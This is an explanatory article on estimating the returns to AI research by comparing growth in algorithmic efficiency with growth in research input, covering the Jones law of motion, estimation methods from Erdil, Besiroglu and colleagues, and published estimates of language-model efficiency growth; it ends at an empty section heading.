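# Estimating returns to AI research by comparing growth in researchers with algorithmic progress

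## What is being compared, and why?

Artificial intelligence systems improve partly because developers use more computing power ("compute") and partly because researchers find ways to get the same results with less, which is called algorithmic progress. Economists and AI forecasters want to know how much algorithmic progress a given amount of research produces. A common way to estimate this is to compare how fast better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result with how fast the research effort behind those algorithms has grown. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the returns to research, written r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input.

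### The two quantities

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when the same result takes half the compute. In an example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the fixed level is the score of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting the next piece of a text. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match that score by a factor of 700, so a run that would have taken a machine a month with 2019 methods takes about an hour with 2026 methods. A factor of 700 is about nine and a half doublings, so training efficiency on this measure doubled roughly every nine months.

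One score from one old model is a narrow measure of progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would also cover how well models perform on practical tasks, and whether an improvement saves as much in a small training run as in a large one. The GPT-2 case also concerns only training. Algorithms can also reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, and that gain grows at its own rate, so a figure for algorithmic progress means little unless the reader knows whether it describes training a model or running one.

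The research input to algorithmic progress consists of researchers and engineers, the compute they use for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that write the code and run the experiments. Many estimates use only the human part, research labor, because it can be measured from author names and staff counts.

Economists often start from spending instead and divide it by a researcher's wage. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Its "effective number of researchers" is 1,000 in both years. If half the money goes on equipment, the industry employs only 500 scientists, but the effective number is still 1,000, because the measure counts spending on equipment as if it were spending on researchers.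 The difference is large in AI, where researchers' salaries are only about a third of the cost of training a model, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Suppose efficiency doubles every 8 months and the number of researchers doubles every 12 months. Over two years, efficiency doubles three times and the number of researchers doubles twice, so r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of researchers, is 1.5.

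Yearly growth rates give the same answer if you take logarithms first. In the example, efficiency grows by 183 percent a year and the number of researchers by 100 percent. Dividing those percentages gives 1.83, but dividing the monthly percentages for the same example gives 1.52. Measuring growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, removes the discrepancy. Efficiency grows by a factor of 2.83 a year and researchers by a factor of 2; ln 2.83 is 1.04, ln 2 is 0.69, and the ratio is again 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues also use logarithms, and take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year, so their r is ln 3 divided by ln 3, or 1.

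People care whether r is above 1 because AI systems may come to do all of the research, and each gain in efficiency would then also enlarge the research workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, in that case, progress would fade if r were below 1 and would keep accelerating for as long as r stayed above 1.

### Where the method came from

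The comparison comes from the economics of growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) asked whether a given research effort still produces the percentage growth it once did. They compared research effort with output growth in computer chips, crop yields, medicine and the US economy as a whole. Their best-known result is about chips. The density of components on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's law), but achieving that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

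For the whole economy, the output measure was total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labor and capital. It grew by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different procedure and got an r of about 0.32, which means each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as many researchers as the one before.

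The 0.32 figure is less secure than its frequent citation suggests. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, refitted the same data with more elaborate statistics and got about 0.25. They also could not rule out that research input, as Bloom and colleagues had measured it, had no influence on productivity. Anyone who accepts the 0.32 is relying on a prior belief that researchers drive productivity, because the data alone hardly establish it.

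"Ideas get harder to find" means that steady percentage growth takes a rising research effort. This is compatible with rapid progress and with any positive r, including values above 1. In the example with r at 1.5, efficiency keeps doubling every 8 months because the number of researchers rises by about 59 percent during each doubling. With a constant staff, the doublings would come more and more slowly. Chips are a real example. Over four decades, chip density doubled every two years, or about twenty times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. That puts r somewhere near 5, so each doubling of density took roughly 15 percent more researchers than the one before. If ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant staff could sustain the same percentage growth forever and r would be infinite.

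AI research has ideas that can each be used only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions two of the easier ones: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Later improvements have to come from less obvious ideas.

Some economists object to the word "harder". Clancy illustrates the dispute with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, on a roughly constant research effort. Yields began at about 100 bushels and ended at about 150, so the growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues would call this declining research productivity; their critics answer that the same effort kept producing the same number of extra bushels. The critics have a point about corn, but there is a practical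 reason to measure algorithmic efficiency in proportions: a doubling lets the same machines do twice as much work, whatever the starting level.

Tom Davidson divided the two growth rates in a 2023 study of how fast AI might advance. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, extended the work on crops and chips to software. They called dividing the growth rates the naive method and compared it with fuller statistical fits of the Jones law of motion, the equation from growth economics behind the ratio. They were interested in software because it is arguably the nearest available stand-in for AI research. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, where they measured input by the number of tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and two older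 kinds of problem-solving software, they counted the authors who had published on the subject.

Epoch AI's central estimates of the returns to software R&D fell on both sides of 1. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary for general readers, Epoch AI judged the results consistent with software progress that feeds on itself, but not strong evidence for it.

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the approach directly to automated AI research in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. Bloom and colleagues had used research effort and output to describe past research by humans. Eth and Davidson asked about a future in which AI systems do the research, so they had to estimate the returns for those systems from returns measured on human researchers.

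AI developers and policy researchers soon began discussing the number. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), discusses Bloom and colleagues' definition and Epoch AI's software estimates. It calls the evidence inconclusive and recommends preparing for returns high enough to sustain accelerating growth. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report data that would improve estimates of r. One example is how the companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

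### Weak points

Estimates of r for AI share three weak points: the efficiency data, the choice of labor measure, and the growth in compute over the same period.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it, either by tracking how the resources needed to reach a fixed score on one benchmark change over the years, or by fitting a statistical model to many systems and averaging the gains. Erdil and colleagues consider neither approach completely satisfactory, but better than having no data. One estimate collected by Cunningham and colleagues has efficiency tripling each year in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from text, while another has it growing tenfold each year across all of model development. If research effort triples each year, the lower estimate gives an r of 1 and the higher one an r of 2.1.

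The denominator, growth in the number of researchers, leaves as much room for choice. For a chess engine, the count could include only people who work on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who does research on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and faster growth gives a lower r. For AI, estimates in Cunningham and colleagues show total staff at the leading companies, including employees who do no research, growing two- to threefold a year. If efficiency triples each year, r is about 1.6 if staff doubles and 1 if it triples. Uncertainty about headcount alone therefore leaves open whether r is at the threshold or well above it.

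Even an accurate count of researchers would leave a different problem, because researchers also had more compute. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and researchers used part of it for experiments. A ratio that leaves out experimental compute attributes its contribution to the researchers. Suppose that researchers, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency all triple every year. The ratio is 1, but it reflects growth in both researchers and compute, and doubling the researchers alone could yield much less than a doubling of efficiency. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, software progress would be harder to sustain with a fixed stock of hardware, however many human or AI researchers were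 working on it.

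## How does a ratio of two growth rates reveal the returns to research?

Dividing one growth rate by the other is a shortcut through an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth across a whole economy. Economists have since applied it to single technologies. The equation, known as the Jones law of motion, makes the growth of efficiency depend on how much research is under way and on how far efficiency has already risen:

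g_A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, g_A is its growth rate in log points a year, and I is research input. The scaling constant θ (theta) converts units of research into a rate of progress.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. Doubling research input multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, because they partly repeat each other's work.

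The exponent β (beta) is the difficulty parameter. Each doubling of efficiency divides the rate of progress by 2^β if research input stays the same. With β at 0.417, for example, every doubling of efficiency slows later progress by about 25 percent.

Erdil and colleagues point out that other growth theories are special cases of this law. Setting β to 0 and λ to 1 gives Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which ideas never get harder to find. If both exponents are 0, efficiency grows at a fixed rate regardless of the amount of research. Bloom and colleagues summarize their approach as growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. This is the Jones law with λ at 1, where research productivity is θ A^(−β) and falls as efficiency rises.

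The law only suits a measure of A that eventually grows exponentially when research input does. Chess engines, for example, are rated in Elo, a scale on which each doubling of computing time adds roughly the same number of points. Erdil and colleagues therefore converted the ratings into efficiency, counting a gain of about 99 Elo points as one doubling. Using the raw rating in the equation would have made steady doublings of efficiency look like slowing growth.

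AI research may also fall outside the conditions the law was written for. Two researchers at Epoch AI note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) that Jones had in mind an economy whose research input and productivity grow by a few percent a year. The law also puts no limit on parallel work, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, although real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

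### Deriving the ratio

The ratio follows from the law in two steps. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiples:

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Differentiating with respect to time removes θ, which is constant. The rate of change of ln A is g_A, and the rate of change of ln I is the growth rate of research input, g_I. This leaves:

d ln g_A/dt = λ g_I − β g_A

The left side is the proportional rate at which progress speeds up or slows down. On the right, λ g_I is the push from growing research and β g_A is the drag from rising difficulty. In balanced growth, push and drag cancel and the left side is zero, so λ g_I = β g_A. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

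g_A/g_I = λ/β = r

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.417, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then divides the rate of progress by about 1.33. Restoring the old rate takes 1.78 times as much research input, because the square root of 1.78 is about 1.33. A factor of 1.78 is five-sixths of a doubling, so efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of research input.

The law also explains why efficiency growth should settle at r times g_I, the growth rate of research input, as long as g_I stays constant. If efficiency grows faster than that, the rising difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the growth in research input, and efficiency growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens and efficiency growth speeds up.

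Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result without assuming that λ and β stay constant forever. In their version, the ratio measures the returns during the period of balanced growth. Returns could differ later, for instance once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

### Why the ratio cannot give λ or β

Balanced growth determines the ratio of the two exponents but not either exponent alone. An r of 1.2 could come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.83, or from a λ of 0.1 and a β of 0.083. With θ adjusted to match, both pairs produce the same history of steady growth. But if a company doubled its research staff overnight, progress would be twice as fast if λ were 1 and only 7 percent faster if λ were 0.1.

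To separate the exponents, an analyst needs periods in which research input and efficiency moved differently, and these are scarce even in long records. In Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, the correlation between productivity and research input is 0.974. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues multiply the number of observations by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation, to get the effective number. By that rule, 67 years of data are about as useful for estimating the separate exponents as three uncorrelated observations.

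As expected, the fit to the US data leaves both exponents very uncertain but gives a much more precise estimate of their ratio, r. The estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, and the estimate of β is 5.4, with a standard error of about 2.5. The estimate of r is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06 after excluding the implausible case in which more research slows progress.

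### What happens when hiring speeds up

Away from balanced growth, the left side of the equation is not zero, and the measured ratio differs from r:

g_A/g_I = r − (d ln g_A/dt)/(β g_I)

The ratio is too low while progress is speeding up and too high while it is slowing down.

Suppose again that r is 1.2 and λ is 0.5. Research input has grown by 0.30 log points a year, or 35 percent, for long enough that efficiency growth has settled at 0.36 log points a year. Then companies start hiring faster, and research input grows by 0.86 log points a year, more than doubling annually. The number of researchers doesn't jump on the day the hiring rate changes, so efficiency is still growing at 0.36. The measured ratio immediately drops to 0.36 divided by 0.86, or 0.42, although r is still 1.2.

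As the extra researchers accumulate, efficiency growth rises towards its new balanced rate of 1.03, and the ratio recovers:

| Years after the change | Efficiency growth (log points a year) | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.17 |

The ratio is incorrectly below 1 for a little over five years. Averaging does not remove the error, since average efficiency growth divided by average input growth over the first three years is 0.61.

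The speed of recovery depends on λ, which cannot be inferred from the ratio. The measured ratio would climb back above 1 in about two and a half years if λ were 1, but would take more than ten years if λ were 0.25. A slowdown in hiring causes the opposite error. If research input returned to its old growth rate after efficiency growth had reached 1.03, the ratio would jump to 3.4.

AI companies hired very quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Information reported that in 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February to 770, and Anthropic from 85 at the start of the year to 300. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff grew 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind, or 0.69, 0.88 and 0.34 log points. The faster rate in the example is therefore realistic for a young AI company. The slower rate is only illustrative, and research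 input across the whole field, including universities, probably accelerated less than staff at the newest companies.

A ratio calculated from these years is still likely to be too low, especially if its two growth rates come from different periods. Cunningham and colleagues get their r of 1 by combining an estimate of efficiency growth published in 2024 with estimates of staff growth that run to 2025. The efficiency estimate therefore cannot include discoveries by researchers hired in 2025.

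Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress to calculate a ratio for OpenAI after ChatGPT, when its staff grew by 0.85 log points a year. They consider the evidence for steady progress weak. Progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the correction term is positive and the ratio understates r.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that the ratio is approximately right when efficiency growth is roughly constant, and they consider the smooth record of algorithmic progress a reasonable basis for using it. But how constant the growth has to be depends on β. If hiring jumped by the same amount and r were still 1.2, but λ were 0.1 and β were 0.083, efficiency growth would rise only from 0.36 to 0.38 in the first year. That change is far too small for current data to detect, yet the ratio would drop to 0.42. A smooth record of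 progress is therefore weak evidence that the ratio is accurate, unless research input also grew smoothly.

### Correcting for past research

The error arises because today's efficiency depends on all the research done so far, while g_I measures only how fast research is growing now. Solving the Jones law exactly shows that the increase in A^β over any period is proportional to the total of I^λ over that period.

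When λ is known, Erdil and colleagues use this solution to correct the ratio by replacing growth in current research input with growth in the accumulated total. In the hiring example, the total of I^0.5 is still growing by 0.15 log points a year just after the jump, because it consists almost entirely of earlier research. Dividing 0.15 by the efficiency growth of 0.36 gives 0.417, the correct β. The correction works only if the analyst knows λ and has records from when efficiency was much lower, and AI researchers seldom have either.

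The exact solution also shows that the simple ratio can work without balanced growth. If research input rises continuously and λ is very large, the most recent research dominates the accumulated total, and the ratio of average growth rates approaches r. But most economists expect λ to be modest. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at one time.

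Bloom and colleagues used a different method for the US economy. They assumed that λ is 1, calculated research productivity in different periods, and estimated β by comparing the fall in research productivity with the rise in total factor productivity. This method works without steady growth but requires assuming a value for λ. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the resulting error in β is only a few percent for the US data, but they advise against the method because the error can be much larger elsewhere.

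### Four ways to estimate r

With more data, an analyst can fit the Jones law directly instead of assuming balanced growth. Erdil and colleagues compared the simple ratio with three ways to do this.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | Average growth rates of efficiency and research input | Balanced growth, or rising input with a large λ |
| Log-linear regression | Frequent measurements of both, with efficiency rising in every interval | Research input varies little within an interval |
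| Maximum likelihood | Many measurements of both | A correct description of the random variation in progress |
| Bayesian inference | As little as one average growth rate of efficiency, plus a record of research input | A correct description of the random variation, and starting probabilities for λ and β |

The chess engine Stockfish is the paper's clearest example of the simple ratio going wrong. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, for a ratio of about 2.4, but maximum likelihood estimation put r at about 0.82. The fitted exponents (λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48) explain the gap. At those average growth rates, they imply that rising difficulty slowed progress much more than extra testing sped it up, so efficiency's growth rate should have been falling by roughly 17 percent a year. Stockfish was therefore far from balanced growth, in the opposite direction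 from the hiring example.

Log-linear regression uses the logarithmic form of the law. The analyst calculates the growth rate of efficiency in each interval, then regresses its logarithm on the logarithms of efficiency at the start of the interval and of average research input. The two coefficients are estimates of −β and λ, respectively. Standard software can run the regression in seconds, so it is useful as a first pass and as a check on more elaborate methods.

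Regression fails if efficiency stands still or falls during any interval, because the change is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression on it. Longer intervals would smooth over such declines, but research input would then vary more within each interval, making the approximation worse. The correlation between efficiency and research input also limits regression. If both grow exponentially, regression can recover only r, which the simple ratio already gives.

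Maximum likelihood uses a version of the law in which progress is partly random. The analyst chooses the parameters that make the observed history most probable. Because this version allows for random setbacks, the method can handle a productivity series that sometimes falls. It can also handle sudden jumps, such as Stockfish's in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate board positions. Erdil and colleagues accommodated that jump by using a random process with occasional large leaps.

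The analyst has to choose the form of this randomness. In one version of the law, each unit of research has its own luck, while in another, all research done at the same moment shares the same luck. The two versions look almost identical, but Erdil and colleagues found that switching between them substantially changed their estimates of λ, β and r. Maximum likelihood is the most accurate of the four methods when the model is right and the data are plentiful, but regression may be safer when the analyst is unsure of the model.

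The amount of data also limits what analysts can estimate. The law has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), so fitting it requires growth data from at least three periods, or four to allow for even simple random variation. The chess data easily meet this requirement, with 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of tests. For language models, computer vision and most other software, analysts have only a single average growth rate covering several years.

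None of the four methods accounts for the possibility that progress attracts researchers. If people move into a field because it looks promising, research input and progress will rise together even if the newcomers contribute little. Economists usually handle this problem by finding a variable that affects progress only through its effect on research input. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for chess but found no convincing one.

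### Learning from a single growth rate

Of the three fitting methods, only Bayesian inference works with a single average growth rate. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over the parameters, called the prior, and gives more weight to values that would have made the observed growth likely.

Erdil and colleagues chose a deliberately vague prior, giving λ and β each a median of 1 and a 90 percent range of about 0.08 to 12.7. This implied a 90 percent range for r of about 0.03 to 37. For computer vision, they then added yearly counts of authors in the field and one observation, that efficiency had doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The range for r narrowed to 0.8 to 2.4.

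A single observed growth rate can narrow the range of r this much because, under the law, most combinations of λ and β lead to efficiency growth near r times g_I once research input has grown for years. The observed rate therefore rules out values of r far from the simple ratio. For computer vision, the updated median was 1.44 and the simple ratio was 1.45, so the Bayesian calculation mostly added a margin of error to the ratio.

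The separate exponents remained uncertain, and the 90 percent range for λ in computer vision still ran from 0.3 to 6. Ho and Whitfill, who used the same method for language models, concede that such estimates can put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They attribute this partly to a lack of data and hope that r is more reliable than either exponent.

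A single growth rate also cannot show whether the law is correct. Epoch AI notes that goodness of fit cannot be tested with one data point, since almost any model can match one number. An average also does not show whether progress accelerated during the period, which an analyst would need to know to correct the ratio for a burst of hiring.

The prior has some influence too. Erdil and colleagues chose one under which efficiency and research input would typically grow exponentially together, as they have in many fields. When observed progress is much slower than that, the calculation tends to attribute the shortfall partly to diminishing returns, which lowers r. Their ranges also rest on the assumption that author counts are a good measure of research, and would be wider if they included uncertainty about that. They still prefer Bayesian inference to the simple ratio, because both depend on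 the same law and the Bayesian version at least gives some idea of the uncertainty.

### Testing whether research input matters

Any two growing quantities have a ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. Before interpreting that ratio as a return to research, an analyst would want evidence that research input affects efficiency at all, which in the Jones law means that λ is above 0.

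Erdil and colleagues tested this by fitting the law twice, once with λ free to vary and once with λ fixed at 0. Fixing λ at 0 removes the research data from the model, so the rate of progress depends only on the level of efficiency already reached. The version with λ free always fits at least as well because it has an extra parameter, so the test is whether it fits better by more than chance would explain.

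For US productivity, including research input did not improve the fit enough to reject chance as the explanation. If research input had no effect, an improvement this large would still occur about 13 percent of the time, and economists usually want a figure below 5 percent before they reject chance. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the law to 100 randomly varied versions of the data, λ was negative in six of them.

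The figure for chess was better, at about 0.4 percent. Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions to the first 80 percent of the chess data and used them to predict the rest. The version with λ free gave the remaining data about 16 times as much probability as the other version. They chose the 80 percent cutoff so that the 2020 jump would fall in the fitted data, since otherwise the comparison would have depended mostly on which version happened to allow for large jumps. They consider the evidence weaker than they would like and think extra controls could overturn it.

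Chess is unusual in having a measure of research input that significantly improves the fit. Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure does. One reason is that the measures are poor. A count of researchers in one field misses ideas borrowed from neighboring fields, and a count of patents can jump because the law changed. If much of a measure's movement is unrelated to research effort, the measure will seem to have little effect on progress, and the estimate of λ will be low.

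Smooth growth also limits what the ratio can reveal, and counting researchers more accurately would not help. In balanced growth, efficiency rises at a constant rate. It also does so in a model where λ and β are both 0 and researchers contribute nothing, so the two models fit the data equally well. Balanced growth therefore makes the simple ratio accurate but also makes it impossible to tell from the data whether research input matters. In the model where researchers contribute nothing, r is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, but dividing the two growth rates still produces a number.

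Failing this test is therefore not evidence that researchers contribute nothing. There are good independent reasons to think that they improve algorithms, most obviously that people wrote them. But those reasons support only a λ above 0 and do not show that a particular count of authors or employees is the right measure of research input.

A sudden change in hiring could provide better evidence about λ, because research input would depart from its earlier trend. In the earlier example, with r at 1.2, efficiency growth two years after the jump would be about 0.77 log points a year if λ were 1, 0.58 if it were 0.5 and 0.40 if it were 0.1. The hiring surge after ChatGPT makes the simple ratio unreliable, but it could help to estimate λ. That would require consistent yearly measurements of algorithmic efficiency before and after 2022.

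## How fast has algorithmic efficiency grown?

Most central estimates put growth in the training efficiency of language models between twofold and tenfold a year. The main estimate for inference, which means running finished models, is about threefold a year. For a given growth rate of research labor, doubling the estimate in log points doubles r. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and years, and partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean different things.

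### Matching an old result with less compute

The most direct approach is to choose a past result and measure how much compute later methods need to match it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image classification in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They re-implemented popular later models and found that the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Efficiency therefore grew by 0.54 log points a year, doubling about every 15 months.

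The estimated rate can vary greatly with the performance target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated that the compute needed to reach 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months. The halving time was 5.4 months for 84 percent accuracy and 0.67 months for 88 percent. Ho and colleagues found a smaller spread for language models, with efficiency doubling every 15 months if the target was Megatron-LM's performance and every 6 months if it was GPT-2's.

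Few models perform close to any one performance target, and those near a demanding target may all be recent. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

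### Separating compute from algorithms

To use many models at once, researchers fit a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from. Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. N is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and a, b, p and q are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D.

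The next step is to let better algorithms act as if they enlarged the model and its data. If algorithms make parameters more effective at a rate n and data more effective at a rate d, then after t years the law becomes:

L = E + (a/N^p) e^(−pnt) + (b/D^q) e^(−qdt)

Comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows how much scale reduces the loss, which determines p and q. Among models of similar size, the loss still falls from year to year for reasons other than scale, and this decline determines the products pn and qd. Dividing pn by p and qd by q converts a year of progress into an equivalent increase in scale.

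For data, the fitted exponent q was 0.040 and the yearly term qd was 0.036. Dividing qd by q gives d = 0.90, so a year of better algorithms reduced the loss as much as 0.90 log points of extra data. For parameters, the corresponding figures were 0.068 and 0.004, so the equivalent rate, n, is 0.06. Because compute depends on the product of parameters and data, algorithmic efficiency grew by the sum of the two rates, 0.96 log points a year.

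The headline estimate is slightly higher, at 0.99, and is the median over many resamplings of the data. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3).

Ho and colleagues fitted the law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on three standard text datasets, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They tested how well about 90 versions of the equation predicted the scores of models left out of the fit, and the ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. Ho's 2026 essay reports a much wider interval from updated data, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, around the same central estimate of about threefold. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier used the same approach for ImageNet and estimated a halving time of 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

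The estimate of the total is more reliable than the estimates of its parts. Neither n nor d differs significantly from zero, because a fit that raises one usually lowers the other, and small changes in the fitting procedure can shift most of the gain from data to parameters. There is also little sign that the pace changed. Ho and colleagues looked for a speedup after each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced one only after the start of 2017, but they had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

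Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, so the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. It relies on the assumption that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one.

### What else the estimate picks up

A fit of this kind measures the fall in loss that parameters and data do not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure total factor productivity, as the growth in output left over after accounting for capital and labor. Because the fit contains no information about algorithms, anything that improves over time and is missing from the equation counts as algorithmic progress.

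Data quality is one omission, since D measures only how much text a model learned from. Another is context length, the amount of preceding text a model can take into account. Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that longer contexts produced a yearly reduction in loss 10 to 60 percent as large as the reduction from everything they counted as algorithmic progress. Researchers may also have adopted test procedures that give better scores over the years, but that is unlikely to explain much of a residual this large.

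An error in the estimated effect of scale also ends up in the residual. The fitted law assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. In reality some have better algorithms than others, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025) analyzes the consequences in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If developers with better algorithms tend to use less data, models trained on more data will tend to have worse algorithms, so the fit will understate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

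Ho and colleagues' fit may overstate progress in data efficiency. Its exponent q is 0.04, but experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give about 0.37, nine times as large. Dividing the yearly term by 0.37 instead of 0.04 would reduce estimated progress in data efficiency from 0.90 to about 0.10 log points a year.

Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass because the studies also differ in other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the range of model sizes in their data, over which the competing exponents are hard to tell apart. The bias could also have the opposite sign if the developers with the best algorithms also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year appeared as 93 percent when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was −0.5, and as 16.5 percent when it was +0.5.

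### Estimates for newer models

Predicting Wikipedia text is a poor guide to what current models can do, so later studies replaced the loss with broader measures of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models on a single scale by their scores on many tests. Among models in Meta's LLaMA family, each additional log point of training compute raised the score by 0.18 units on that scale, while better software added 0.30 units a year. Dividing 0.30 by 0.18 gives 1.67 log points, a fivefold yearly gain in efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 10. The estimate for the LLaMA 2 family was a fourfold gain.

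The study's main estimate across model families is about sixfold, according to Ho's essay, but a simpler regression gave 20-fold and direct matching of models gave 10-fold. g_A therefore ranges from 1.8 to 3.0 log points, depending on the method.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a measure closer to practical work, the time horizon estimated by the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the time people need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or 1.19 log points a year. To estimate how much of that growth came from compute, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. A 1 percent increase in training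 compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45 percent.

At that rate, compute alone would have had to grow by about 2.6 log points a year to produce the observed trend. Actual training compute grew by roughly half that. The remaining 1.27 log points a year, or about 3.5-fold, is algorithmic progress, with a 95 percent interval of 0.67 to 3.61 log points, or 2-fold to 37-fold. The result is sensitive to the estimated effect of compute, which comes from only two families. If a 1 percent increase in compute lengthened the horizon by 0.40 percent instead of 0.45, the estimate would be about fivefold a year.

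Unlike Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, the time-horizon figure includes some of the gains from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained language model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Post-training has become much more important since 2024, but developers publish little about how much compute it uses. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training's contribution at threefold a year, without explaining how it reached that figure. Under another estimate, reasoning models brought a one-time gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests.

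Ho's own best guess in the 2026 essay is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Ho bases this judgment on the published estimates and says it could change from day to day. One direct comparison in the essay suggests slower growth, of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a test of general knowledge.

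### Training, inference and sample efficiency

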